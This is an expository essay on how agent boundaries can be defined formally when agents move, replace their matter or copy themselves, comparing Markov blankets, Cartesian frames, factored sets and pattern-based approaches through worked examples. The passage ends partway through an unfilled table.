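# Agent boundaries that shift over time: metabolism, tool use and copying

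## Two ways to define where an agent ends

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, and its boundary is whatever separates it from those surroundings. The natural boundary for a bacterium is its cell membrane, and for a person it is the skin. Biologists, philosophers of mind and AI researchers have all looked for a more exact definition, partly because these boundaries can change. A bacterium replaces the molecules of its membrane while it lives. A person who picks up a stick can reach a branch that was out of reach before. A program can run on two machines at once, and then it is unclear how many agents there are.

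Two kinds of formal definition are in use. One uses Markov blankets, a concept from statistics. It places the agent's boundary at a layer of variables, chosen so that once you know their values, also knowing the state of the outside doesn't help you predict the inside. The other uses Cartesian frames, which draw on game theory and set theory. The agent and the environment each have a set of ways they can be, and each combination of the two determines which possible world results. Researchers usually state both definitions for an agent whose interface (the channels through which it and its surroundings affect each other) stays fixed.

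### Independence in a chain of three variables

Take a lamp, a light sensor, and a relay inside a box. The lamp is on half the time. The sensor matches the lamp nine times in ten, and the relay matches the sensor nine times in ten. Those figures fix the probability of every combination:

| Lamp | Sensor | Relay | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | on | 0.405 |
| on | on | off | 0.045 |
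| on | off | on | 0.005 |
| on | off | off | 0.045 |
| off | on | on | 0.045 |
| off | on | off | 0.005 |
| off | off | on | 0.045 |
| off | off | off | 0.405 |

A table like this is a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values of the variables in a model. The lamp and relay are correlated, since the relay is on 82% of the time when the lamp is on and 18% when it is off. In information theory, the strength of that link is 0.32 bits, where one bit is the information gained from a fair coin toss.

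Now keep only the rows in which the sensor is on. With the lamp on, the relay is on in 0.405 out of 0.450, or 90%. With the lamp off, it is on in 0.045 out of 0.050, which is also 90%. Someone who already knows the state of the sensor learns nothing about the relay by looking at the lamp. Statisticians call lamp and relay conditionally independent given the sensor. Conditional mutual information measures how far a system is from that condition:

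I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) · log₂ [ p(x,y|z) / ( p(x|z) · p(y|z) ) ]

Here X is the lamp, Y the relay and Z the sensor, and the sum runs over all eight rows. Conditional independence makes the top and bottom of the fraction equal in every row, so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. If a second wire connects the lamp directly to the relay, the sum becomes positive, and its size in bits is the amount of information that bypasses the sensor. Biological systems are unlikely to give exactly zero, but the sum still measures how close they are to conditional independence.

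### Markov blankets

The sensor is a very small Markov blanket. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the term in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose arrows never form a loop and run from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its own arrows point to), and its children's other parents.

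The blanket includes those other parents because fixing the value of a child creates a link between its parents, so an observer who wants to cut every link has to fix the other parents too. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Another neighbour, John, telephones when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes calls when it hasn't gone off. Surges and movement are normally unrelated. But once the owner knows that the alarm went off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely, because something must have triggered it. The blanket of "movement" therefore contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. The blanket of "John calls" contains only the alarm and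 the tinnitus.

In the general definition, a set of variables is a Markov blanket between an inside and an outside whenever I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0. This condition depends only on the joint distribution, so it doesn't require a causal graph. A structural blanket is the narrower case in which the Markov blanket consists of named nodes that cut a causal graph in two.

For graphs without loops the recipe always delivers a set that meets the general condition. Living things are full of loops, and there it can fail. Miguel Aguilera and Christopher Buckley make this point in a commentary published with Bruineberg and colleagues. They had analysed linear systems with feedback, held away from equilibrium, and found that for most parameter settings the nodes that cut the graph do not screen off one side from the other. A cell might touch its surroundings only through its membrane and still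 fail the test. The trouble is easiest to see by adding time. Suppose that the membrane's state a second ago affected both inside and outside, and that the membrane has since changed. Inside and outside now carry traces of a common cause which the membrane's present state no longer records, so they stay correlated even for an observer who knows that state. (The analysis covers linear systems only. Aguilera and Buckley expected nonlinear ones to be worse, but had not shown it.)

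The neuroscientist Karl Friston brought Markov blankets into biology with his free energy principle, which holds that anything separated from its surroundings by such a blanket can be described as inferring the state of those surroundings. In a 2013 simulation, he let particles drift through a viscous fluid under short-range forces, with a third of them unable to exert any electrochemical force on the rest. Once the particles had clumped together, he recorded which ones electrochemically affected which and took the eight most densely coupled as the inside. Their blanket consisted of their parents, their children and their children's other parents.

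He then divided the blanket into sensory and active states. Sensory states are the blanket states whose parents lie outside, and active states are the rest, which typically have effects outside. Together they make up the agent's interface. In the simulation, the sensory and active particles formed a shell around the inside, rather like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find the shell unremarkable, since short-range forces and closely packed particles would produce one anyway. They add that Friston counted electrochemical influence but ignored the Newtonian forces in the same simulation, and that a different threshold for counting one particle as affecting another would have given a very different graph.

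### Cartesian frames and the umbrella

Cartesian frames describe an agent by what it could do and what would result, without using probability. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of ways the agent can be, E is the set of ways the environment can be, and · is a function that takes one of each and returns the world they jointly produce. A finite frame is a matrix with a row for each option of the agent, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present frames as a generalization of the decision matrix that decision theorists use. Each world can be a complete history, so the definition has no time variable.

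In Garrabrant's running example the weather is rain or sun, and the agent carries an umbrella or doesn't:

| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

A property of the world is a set of worlds. For example, "it is raining" is {ur, nr}. A property is ensurable if at least one row lies entirely inside the set, meaning the agent has an option that brings the property about whatever the environment does. It is preventable if at least one row lies entirely outside the set, and controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable. Carrying an umbrella, {ur, us}, is controllable here, and so is going without one. Rain is neither ensurable nor preventable. "Umbrella or rain", {ur, us, nr}, is ensurable but not preventable, because it still holds if the agent leaves the umbrella at home and it rains.

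Observability is less obvious. A property S is observable if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option that produces the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it is not. In other words, the agent can make its choice depend on S. In the small matrix the agent can do this only for trivial properties (the one that holds in every world and the one that holds in none). To let the agent see the weather, Garrabrant adds two rows:

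| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

Now rain is observable, because for any two rows, some row matches the first in the rainy worlds and the second in the sunny ones. For "umbrella" and "no umbrella", that row is "umbrella only in rain". Seeing the weather here means having policies that depend on it, so the matrix doesn't include an eye or a window. Garrabrant also builds the same matrix by starting with one agent that faces only rain and another that faces only sun, then letting a single agent make both choices.

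In a third column, a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every row gives the same world m. With this column added, the agent controls nothing, because it cannot prevent any property that includes m or ensure any property that excludes it. It can still ensure "umbrella unless meteor". The meteor also counts as observable, even though the agent never exists in the world where it strikes, because every conditional policy is trivially available when the agent's choice makes no difference. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant accepts this result and points to a further operation, "assume", that restores control on the condition that no meteor comes.

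No property is both controllable and observable, provided that the environment has at least one possible state. Suppose that in some column one row gives a world in S and another gives a world outside it. If S were observable, the agent would also have a policy that copies the second row if S holds and the first if it does not. In that column, S would then hold exactly when it fails, which is impossible. An observable property must therefore be constant down every column, while a controllable one varies in every column because one row lies entirely inside it and another entirely outside it. An agent with a single option observes every property and controls none, while an agent that picks the world outright controls every nontrivial property and observes none of them.

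This bears on what happens when an agent's options grow. Extra rows never cost it an ensurable, preventable or controllable property. They can cost it an observable one. Give the umbrella carrier a machine that makes it rain, so that one new row reads ur in both columns, and rain stops being observable, since it now depends partly on the agent. Without such interference the comparison is simpler. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who chooses between a seaside road and a highway and then discovers a third road through the countryside. Her new frame has one more row, and a morphism connects it to the old one. A morphism is a pair of functions, g forwards from old options to new and h backwards from new environments to old, chosen so that a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every old option a and new environment f, where ⋆ is the new frame's evaluation function. Its existence shows that the new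 agent is at least as strong as the old one. (They use related tools to compare an agent before and after it commits itself to something.)

### Dividing objects and factoring states

A finite factored set drops the agent and keeps the idea of free combination. It consists of a finite set of worlds and several ways of sorting them into groups. Each way of sorting is called a factor, and choosing one group from each factor always leaves exactly one world. The four umbrella worlds can be factored into "umbrella or not" and "rain or sun", or into "umbrella or not" and "umbrella matches the weather or not", since either pair of answers combines freely and fixes the world. The history of a property is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two properties are orthogonal, the counterpart of independent, when their histories share no factor, and one comes before another when its history is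 only part of the other's. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, the host introduces the idea with two chess players whose moves depend on guesses about each other, and with the hope of modelling such situations without assuming belief or agency at the start. Factored sets are stricter than frames in one respect. Adding the meteor to the umbrella worlds makes five worlds, and because five is prime, they have no factorization with two or more factors, although the frame is still well defined.

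In the 2022 essay *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant distinguishes two ways of drawing a line around an agent. The first divides up objects, assigning some atoms to the agent and others to the environment. The second factors the state of the world into features of the agent and features of the environment, such that any value of the agent's features can occur with any value of the environment's.

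If each object has its own set of possible states, and any combination of them can occur, then every division of objects into agent and environment yields a factorization, because each state of the world is a state of the agent's objects paired with a state of the environment's objects. But some factorizations don't come from any division of objects. Three on-off switches, for example, have eight joint states. There are three ways to split the switches into two groups, each with one switch in one group and two in the other, but 840 ways to factor the eight states into a two-valued feature and a four-valued one. In one of these factorizations, the first feature is whether switches 1 and 2 agree, and the second is the settings of switches 2 and 3. Every combination of their values can occur, and together they determine the settings of all three switches, but whether switches 1 and 2 agree is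 not the state of any switch or group of switches.

Garrabrant prefers to start from states because the world does not come already divided into objects. Someone who starts with atoms has already chosen a way to factor the state space, and it may be the wrong one. Also, some candidates for agency, such as genes, memes and algorithms, are not collections of atoms. He had hoped that finite factored sets would lead to the one true factorization. By the time of the essay, he no longer expected to find one and thought that several factorizations with no common refinement might have to coexist.

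In the same essay, Garrabrant comes close to reinventing the Markov blanket. He gives the boundary some thickness, so that it belongs to both agent and environment, and requires that inside and outside vary freely once the boundary's state is fixed. This is the same screening-off condition, except that it concerns which combinations of states are possible, regardless of their probability. In the lamp table all eight combinations are possible, so lamp and relay are independent in this sense even when the sensor's state isn't fixed, although statistically they share 0.32 bits. Garrabrant also concedes that factored sets cannot express the direction of an influence, which the division into sensory and active states can. Andrew Critch, whose work on boundaries had prompted the essay, replied that the word "boundary" should also cover factorizations, since social boundaries rarely follow the lines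 between particles, and Garrabrant agreed.

### A blanket belongs to a model

Garrabrant presents a Cartesian frame as one of many ways to divide up the same set of worlds. Writers on the free energy principle have often treated Markov blankets as more than that, and Bruineberg and colleagues criticize them for it. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which simplify inference inside a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real edges between organisms and the world. They compare the first to contour lines on a map and the second to mountains, and object that writers define a Pearl blanket and then draw conclusions about a Friston blanket.

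They give an example in which the two definitions produce different boundaries. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a small hammer, spinal neurons fire and the leg jerks. A voluntary command from the patient's brain could have fired the same neurons. In a graph of this case that takes the voluntary command as the inside, the neurons are the command's child and the hammer is the child's other parent. The hammer therefore belongs to the patient's blanket, and by Friston's division it counts as one of the patient's sensory states. Leaving such parents out would give a more sensible boundary, but conditional independence would no longer define it.

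Making the graph less crude moves the blanket but never gives it a final position. The hammer strikes a tendon, and the tendon's stretch is what reaches the neurons, so adding the tendon to the graph puts it in the blanket in place of the hammer. But there is always a cause still closer to the neurons, down to the ions at the last gate, and the blanket moves each time someone adds one. Rainer Spiegel, another of the commentators, objected that a true knee-jerk reflex involves no voluntary command, and that the puzzle disappears without it. He then granted that a fuller physiological model would bring new puzzles of the same kind, which rather supports the original point. Which blankets exist depends on which variables the modeller includes, and that choice depends on the data and the purpose. Bruineberg and colleagues suspect that if a modeller already has a good reason to prefer one graph,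 that reason mostly determines where the boundary goes and the blanket adds very little.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but reject the sharp divide. A modeller can start by using a blanket only as a tool, then add whatever makes the boundary a boundary, such as the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane. Each addition commits the modeller to more about the mechanism, and so moves them gradually towards a claim about the world. In their view the blanket is still useful because it specifies which part of the model deals with boundaries. Mark Sprevak, in a further commentary, doubts that anyone should have expected a single correct boundary, since agents nest inside one another and overlap. He thinks we must first settle what sort of agent we are discussing.

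That seems a fair answer to the objection that blankets are useless, but a weaker one to the objection that they are relative to a model. In Seth and colleagues' approach, the modeller has to know which mechanism matters before the blanket can represent it. This may be acceptable for an agent that doesn't change, because the modeller can choose sensible variables once and keep them.

When an agent changes over time, it is harder to choose which distribution or split should define its boundary. A blanket is defined for one joint distribution over variables listed in advance, and a frame is one split of whole histories into the agent's part and the environment's. If the agent moves, the variables that made up its edge now describe empty space. If its matter is replaced, the listed atoms are no longer part of it. A new tool adds channels that were not on the list, and copying produces two candidates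 for the agent when the split allows for only one.

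## An agent that moves in response to what it senses

A Markov blanket can enclose a moving object if the object's path is known in advance. Suppose you model a stretch of countryside as a Bayesian network, with one node for the physical contents of each small region at each moment. A train that keeps to its timetable passes through a known series of regions, so you can mark the nodes at its edge at each moment. The marked nodes form a slanted tube through space and time, with the train inside. This becomes a problem when the path depends on something the agent senses on the way, because you don't know in advance which nodes to mark.

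Abram Demski's post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), which he no longer endorses, presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat about this problem. A structural blanket is a set of nodes chosen once for a network that covers every way things could go. Demski's example is a grasshopper that might hop in either of two directions, depending on some stimulus. If the set includes both landing places, it also encloses empty space. If it includes only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be, it has to stop at the moment of the jump. No fixed set contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else. Almost everything we'd want to call an agent responds to stimuli in this way, and the exceptions are mostly things like trains.

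The problem also grows with time. An agent that steps left or right along a line at each signal could be in any of 11 places after ten signals, and could have taken any of 1,024 paths.

Watching where the grasshopper goes doesn't let us draw a blanket around its path, because a blanket is defined by the model's joint distribution, and the observation doesn't change which sets of nodes are blankets in the original model. If we instead update the model on everything that happened, every variable has a known value. Learning one variable then can't change the probability of another, so they are all trivially independent. Every set of nodes is therefore a blanket, whether it surrounds the grasshopper or a nearby hedge.

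Demski allowed that blankets work if the network has a single node for the agent at each moment, wherever it is, or one node for each of its neurons. But you could only build such a network if you already knew what the agent was.

### One bit and two cells

A world with two cells is enough to quantify this. An agent carries a private fair bit m, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An outside signal s, also a fair bit, sends the agent into the left or right cell. The cell it enters then holds m, and the other holds an unrelated fair bit n.

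If you don't know s, you learn 0.19 bits about m from the left cell. The agent is there half the time, which guarantees a match, and the cell matches by luck half of the remaining time, so it matches m three times in four. A fair bit has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a three-in-four match leaves 0.81. From both cells together, you learn 0.5 bits on average. Half the time they agree, and then both show m, so you learn the full bit. When they disagree, you can't tell which one shows m, so you learn nothing.

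| What you look at | Bits about m, signal unknown | Bits about m, signal known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left cell | 0.19 | 1 if the agent went left, otherwise 0 |
| Right cell | 0.19 | 1 if the agent went right, otherwise 0 |
| Both cells | 0.5 | 1 |
| The content of the cell the agent is in | 1 | 1 |

The two cells together also fail as a blanket between m and s. These two bits start out independent but become dependent once the cells' contents are known. If the left cell holds 1 and the right cell holds 0, anyone who learns that the agent went left also learns that m is 1. Averaged over all cases, I(m; s | left, right) is 0.5 bits. The same effect appeared in the burglar alarm example, and Pearl's recipe would add the cells' other parents, s and n, to the blanket. That restores independence, but it makes the outside signal part of the agent's edge, much as the doctor's hammer became part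 of the patient's edge.

Conditioning on s alone is more promising, because the occupied cell then carries the whole bit. But the occupied cell differs for each value of s, so this gives two blankets, one for each conditional distribution, and after ten signals there would be 1,024 blankets.

The last row of the table avoids all this. Call its variable c. It isn't a node in the network, but a function of several nodes: look at s, then read the left cell or the right cell accordingly. It carries 1 bit about m throughout, and I(m; s | c) is zero. (The example is kind to c, since the cell displays everything the agent has inside and leaves nothing to screen off. But if the agent also had a hidden bit with no other way out, c would still pass.)

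Cartesian frames and factored sets can handle c without special treatment. In a Cartesian frame where the agent chooses m and the environment chooses s and n, "the agent's cell holds 1" is controllable, while "the left cell holds 1" is neither ensurable nor preventable. In the corresponding factored set, with factors m, s and n, the history of c is m alone, so c is orthogonal to the signal. The history of the left cell's content includes all three factors.

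This depends on choosing the right factors. The same eight worlds also factor into the signal, the left cell's content and the right cell's content, because those three values determine m and n. Under this factorization, the left cell has the simple history and c has the complicated one. Both factorizations consist of three independent fair bits, so probability doesn't favour either. An observer who saw only the signal and the cells would see three coin tosses and no sign of an agent. Demski has said that he doesn't think frames or factored sets solve the problem of following an agent through space. The example suggests this is because they can express the right split, but someone has to supply it.

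### Blankets made from functions

John Wentworth, another researcher in the same field, replied that Demski's argument used too narrow a notion of a blanket and ruled out only structural blankets. For agent boundaries, Wentworth expected the relevant definition to be the general one, which allows any function of the world's state, such as the variable c, to be the blanket. Demski accepted this. He marked the post as no longer endorsed, then explained that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate nicely to a causal model.

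Wentworth was less sure than Demski that this settled the matter, and he raised an objection himself. If we don't know in advance where the agent will be, he wrote, then presumably we don't know which function of the variables is its blanket. He still thought that agent boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but that the naive setup lacks a piece that specifies where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin make up a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

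Demski seems right about that, since you can define c without knowing which way the agent went. But the definition of c includes a rule for locating the agent in every possible world ("look at s"). The setup of this example provides that rule, whereas someone would have to write one for a grasshopper.

One defence of Markov blankets is that a good model of a grasshopper wouldn't consist of regions of space. Position would be one of the grasshopper's properties, like its age or hunger, so a hop would change that property but not the boundary. That is true of the model, but it leaves open how a person or an AI system would find those properties in the first place.

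Wentworth's work on abstraction suggests where such functions might come from. Someone across the room from a laptop can't detect the voltage in a single transistor, because noise along the way wipes out that information. Only a summary gets through, such as the number on the screen. Wentworth proposes to define an agent's output as the summary of the agent that matters to things far away, and its input as the summary of those things that matters to the agent. This would give a reason to choose some functions over others, but someone must first identify the agent at least roughly, because "far away" means far away from the agent.

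Giving up named nodes creates another problem. In a causal graph, the arrows distinguish sensory states from active ones, but an arbitrary function of the world has no arrows of its own. According to Demski, Eisenstat found Wentworth's reply somewhat satisfying but thought it raised further questions, and Demski guessed that some of these were about causal properties. Demski cared about causal properties in particular because he had aimed the post mainly at Andrew Critch, whose definition of a boundary relies on inputs and outputs.

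In the two-cell world, we can define changing c as writing the new value into the left cell if the signal is "left", and into the right cell otherwise. A commenter on the post proposed a general version, in which we build a causal model out of high-level variables and require every intervention on the detailed model to correspond to an intervention on the high-level one with matching effects. This is easy for c if everything downstream reads only the cell the agent is in. If something downstream always reads the left cell, the effect of changing c depends on s, so the high-level model has to include s as well. We can therefore keep causal structure when we move to functions, but only for functions that meet this extra requirement.

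### Patterns in a single history

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani raised much the same objection in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (2016), seven years before Demski's post. They imagined a sufficiently accurate model of the entire biosphere and asked how to represent the organisms in it. If the model is a field theory, its variables are the field strengths at each point in space. A fixed set of these variables therefore describes a fixed region, which a bacterium can swim out of.

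Choosing a new set of variables at each time step solves this problem for one history, but it doesn't handle what Biehl and colleagues call counterfactual variation. An agent can walk left or right, or eat the apple or the pear, and it occupies different variables depending on which it does. They raise this objection to a 2014 method by David Krakauer and colleagues, which decides at every time step which variables belong to the agent. The method uses mutual information, which averages over all the states the variables could take, so the division is the same in every history. Biehl and colleagues extend the objection to any approach that results in a fixed division of the network's nodes.

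(Models made of particles avoid the difficulty for a while. If each node is a particle and its position is one of its values, an organism that swims away takes its nodes with it. The problem comes back when the organism starts replacing its particles.)

Their alternative is to identify agents with spatiotemporal patterns instead of variables. A spatiotemporal pattern is a set of nodes together with a particular value for each. The left cell's content is a variable that exists in every history, but the pattern "the left cell holds 1" occurs only in some. An agent that goes left can then be one pattern and an agent that goes right another, so no single set of nodes has to cover both.

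Most patterns are junk, of course. A monkey's leg plus a piece of a nearby tree trunk is a pattern too. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, calls the task of choosing among them the problem of identity, and proposes that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. Soap bubbles meet this condition nicely, since half a soap bubble lasts only a split second while a whole one can last for minutes. (He doesn't think soap bubbles are agents. Being an entity is only the first requirement.) The measure is

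ι(x) = min over π of log₂ [ p(x) / ∏ p(x_b) ]

where x is the pattern, π is any way of cutting it into two or more parts, and the x_b are those parts. The pattern is an entity if ι is positive, which means that for every possible cut the whole is more probable than it would be if the parts were independent.

In the two-cell example, suppose m is 1, the agent goes left and the right cell holds 0. The pattern "m is 1 and the left cell holds 1" has a probability of 3/8, compared with 1/4 if its parts were independent, so ι is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58. The pattern "m is 1 and the right cell holds 0" has a probability of only 1/8, so ι is −1 and the pattern isn't an entity. The measure therefore identifies the agent's cell without using the signal, which no fixed set of nodes could do.

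In half of all histories, the right cell holds 1 by chance. The pattern "m is 1 and the right cell holds 1" then also gets 0.58, so the measure can't distinguish the agent's cell from the lookalike. Adding the signal to the patterns breaks the tie. With the signal at "left", the left-cell pattern gets 0.42 and the right-cell pattern gets a negative value. But this makes the signal part of the entity, which is the hammer problem again.

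This is a minor objection, because a single bit is easy to match by chance, and empty air rarely behaves like a grasshopper. A more serious worry is that nobody knows what results the measure gives for anything as complicated as a grasshopper. The examples Biehl works through in detail have two variables, and he considers the calculation unfeasible for large systems without significant approximations.

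It is also unclear what counts as acting, because a pattern already contains everything the entity did and leaves it no freedom to do otherwise. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, address this by comparing possible histories. An entity acts at a given moment if another entity, in another possible history, occupies the same nodes in the same surroundings at that moment but differs from it at the next. They call this an extent action if the two then occupy different nodes, and a value action if only the values differ. To define perception, they hold the entity's past fixed, vary its surroundings, and group together the surroundings that give the same probabilities for what it becomes next.

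In the two-cell world, the signal alone determines where Eisenstat's agent goes, so two histories with the same surroundings never send it to different cells. By this definition, its step is a perception and not an action. Its only action is to put a 0 or a 1 in the cell. If it went left when m and s matched and right when they didn't, the step would depend on the agent as well as the signal, and it would be an extent action.

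Biehl and Polani can define perception uniquely only if two entities with the same past never later differ within a single history. The lookalike is a problem here too, because when both cells hold m, "m is 1 and the left cell holds 1" and "m is 1 and the right cell holds 1" share a past and both occur in the same history. A standard model of an agent, with one fixed series of variables for its memory, meets the condition automatically but allows only value actions. A moving agent needs extent actions, and at the time nobody had worked out information measures for them.

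### The glider

The glider, a small and well-known pattern in the Game of Life, moves and responds to its surroundings. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each update, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of them are. The glider's shape repeats every four updates, one cell further along a diagonal. After twelve updates it has left the three-by-three block where it started, but people still call it the same glider.

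In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Randall Beer (2014) defines a glider as a non-empty three-by-three pattern that reappears after four updates, shifted one cell diagonally. He checked all 512 possible three-by-three patterns and found 16 that qualify, all rotations or reflections of two basic shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket. Beer also counts the ring of cells around the "on" cells as part of the glider and treats it as the boundary, because the next shape won't form unless those cells are off.

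The ring is a boundary because the glider cannot continue without it. This makes it quite unlike a Markov blanket, because every cell in the ring is off whenever there is a glider, so the ring's contents carry no information once you know which shape you are looking at.

The 24 cells just outside the ring can be on or off in 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) combinations. Beer tried all of them on both basic shapes, with the rest of the grid empty, and found that 99.57% destroy the wedge and 99.87% destroy the rocket. The wedge survives the remaining 72,000 or so combinations, and the rocket survives about 22,000. Some of these have no effect. Others turn the glider into one of its other 15 configurations, and it may then move along a different diagonal. A glider's path therefore depends on what it runs into, as Eisenstat's argument requires, and no fixed set of cells can follow it.

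Beer can still follow the glider, because his definition gives a test that anyone can apply at any location on the grid without knowing beforehand where the glider is. He groups the surroundings the glider can survive by the configuration they produce, which gives a map from one glider state to the next. The map has an extra state for "no glider", which is permanent. Its variables are the glider's shape, orientation and handedness, none of which belongs to any single cell. These are the kind of functions of the world that Wentworth had in mind, and Beer has written them down, along with the rule for finding the agent.

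So the glider does answer Eisenstat, at least for a pattern we have already defined. The rule works because Beer knew what a glider was and could list all 16 configurations. It's much less clear how to get such a rule for an entity that nobody has described yet. Beer's broader idea is to look for organizational closure, in which a pattern's processes regenerate the arrangement they depend on. He has found it in the glider, the block (which never changes) and the blinker (which flips between two positions). *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) extends the claim to every stable, oscillating or travelling pattern, but only as a working hypothesis. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul use the glider's closure to derive the conditions under which it can survive.

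Biehl thinks that an automatic search for closures might be possible in principle, but that Beer would first have to decide what happens when closure is interrupted. For example, a collision might disrupt a glider for a few updates before a glider emerges. If closure has to be continuous, the original glider no longer exists. Beer considers requiring only the potential for closure, but a series of disturbances could then leave the pattern with an organization very different from the one that was supposed to define it. He also considers accepting any persistent closure, in which case a blinker could turn into a glider and still be the same individual.

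## A flame travelling along a fuse

If a model's variables describe particles, its blanket can follow a bacterium that swims away. A blanket in a model whose variables describe places can at least surround the patch of air above a candle, where the flame stays while gas streams through it. Neither blanket can follow a flame travelling along a fuse, because each grain of fuel stays where it is and burns for a moment before the flame moves on to other grains in other places.

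Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, held that even a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas molecules leave its surface so quickly that any pattern of interactions among them disappears almost at once. On his account, a blanket needs dependencies that change slowly compared with the states themselves. The parts of a flame's surface are gone before they can screen off anything. A cell's surface may meet the condition, because signals can cross it many times before it changes much.

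The paper also assumes that living systems are ergodic, meaning that the share of time a system spends in a state settles to a fixed probability. Such a system keeps returning to the same set of states, called an attractor. A molecule that drifts away for good doesn't fit this assumption. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston put this more mildly, writing that his treatment "does not easily accommodate" blankets whose particles wander off or get replaced, with a candle flame again the standard example. A footnote suggests a fix in which a state that leaves through one edge of the state space comes back in through another. In effect, the departing molecule and its replacement would count as the same. The main text only assumes that blanket states are well defined over some suitable time scale.

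Losing flames would be a small price for a theory of life, except that, as critics pointed out, cells replace their matter too.

### Steady statistics and fixed membership

In this debate, the word "stationary" covers both the assumption that the probabilities of the system's states have stopped changing and the assumption that the same elements make up the blanket throughout. A theory can drop either assumption and keep the other.

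A moving system can have steady statistics. A beating heart is always changing state, but the probability of finding it in any given state can stay the same from hour to hour. A burning fuse lacks this regularity because it burns only once.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, drop the assumption of steady statistics. They start from the equation

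ẋ(t) = f(x) + ω(t)

where x is the state of the whole system, f is its flow (how the state would change if nothing disturbed it) and ω is random noise. They then assign probabilities to paths, which are whole trajectories through the space of states. The most probable path follows the flow exactly, and a path becomes less probable the more noise it would take to produce it. To describe a path at a single instant, they list the position, velocity, acceleration and so on, from which a Taylor series reconstructs the trajectory nearby.

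*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains how the two descriptions are related. The probability distribution over states can change with time, but the distribution over paths doesn't, and it determines the distribution over states at each moment. A fuse can therefore have a well-defined distribution over paths even though it never reaches a steady state.

The blanket condition now applies to paths as well. If η, b and μ are the paths of the outside, the boundary and the inside, then *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) gives it as

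P(η, μ | b) = P(η | b) · P(μ | b)

so once you know the boundary's whole path, the inside's path tells you nothing more about the outside's.

This removes one of the feedback problems described earlier, in which a membrane affects both sides and then changes. The membrane's path includes its earlier state, so an observer who knows the path also knows the common cause that kept the two sides correlated.

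Knowing the membrane's path can also make the inside and outside dependent. Suppose they are independent fair bits, and the membrane's next state records whether they match. Anyone who knows the path can then work out the outside bit from the inside bit, so given the path, the two share one full bit of information. This is the same effect as in the burglar alarm example. The equations in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), a survey of the theory, avoid it because the inside doesn't directly affect the sensory states and the outside doesn't directly affect the active ones. With independent noise, no part of the boundary then responds directly to both sides.

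The theory still assumes fixed membership, so each variable in x counts as external, sensory, active or internal for the whole interval under study. The flow f must also stay the same over that interval, so Friston and colleagues consider only suitably short intervals. *On Bayesian Mechanics* stresses that a blanket is a boundary in the space of states and need not be one in physical space. An edge could therefore move along a fuse, but someone still has to specify which variables form it. The survey describes the theory as applying to things defined by stipulation.

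### A label for every location at every moment

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, drop the requirement that a thing have fixed membership. They consider it too strict because it excludes flames and other travelling waves, and too loose because it lets any stretch of fuse count as a thing, whether or not it is burning.

They begin with a flame whose boundary they define themselves, as the point y_b(t) between burned and unburned fuse. They require the temperature there to equal the ignition temperature, and otherwise let heat flow as it would in any thin rod. The most probable temperature T then obeys

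(∂/∂t − ∂²/∂y² + h) T = σ² λ(t) δ(y − y_b(t))

The left side describes heat spreading along the fuse and leaking into the air at a rate set by h. The right side is a source of heat that exists only at the boundary. Its strength λ(t) takes whatever value keeps the boundary at the ignition temperature, and σ² is the variance allowed for departures from ordinary heat flow. No particular grain of fuel appears in the equation, so turnover is no longer a problem. But somebody has already picked out the flame that the equation describes. Beck and Ramstead say that the boundaries are user-defined up to this point.

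Finding a boundary in raw measurements is much harder. There are about 10⁹⁵ ways to give each of 200 locations one permanent label out of three. If the labels can change at each of 800 time steps, the exponent becomes 800 times larger. Finding Markov blankets is NP-hard even when they stay still, which means no known method is fast in every case. Blankets are also very common. In a network where each location affects its neighbours, every location has one at every moment. Beck and Ramstead therefore define a family of simple models with blanket structure built in and look for the one that best accounts for the measurements, instead of searching through the blankets one by one.

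In these models, every location gets a label at every time step. For a short flame on a fuse with six locations, sensible labels would look like this:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
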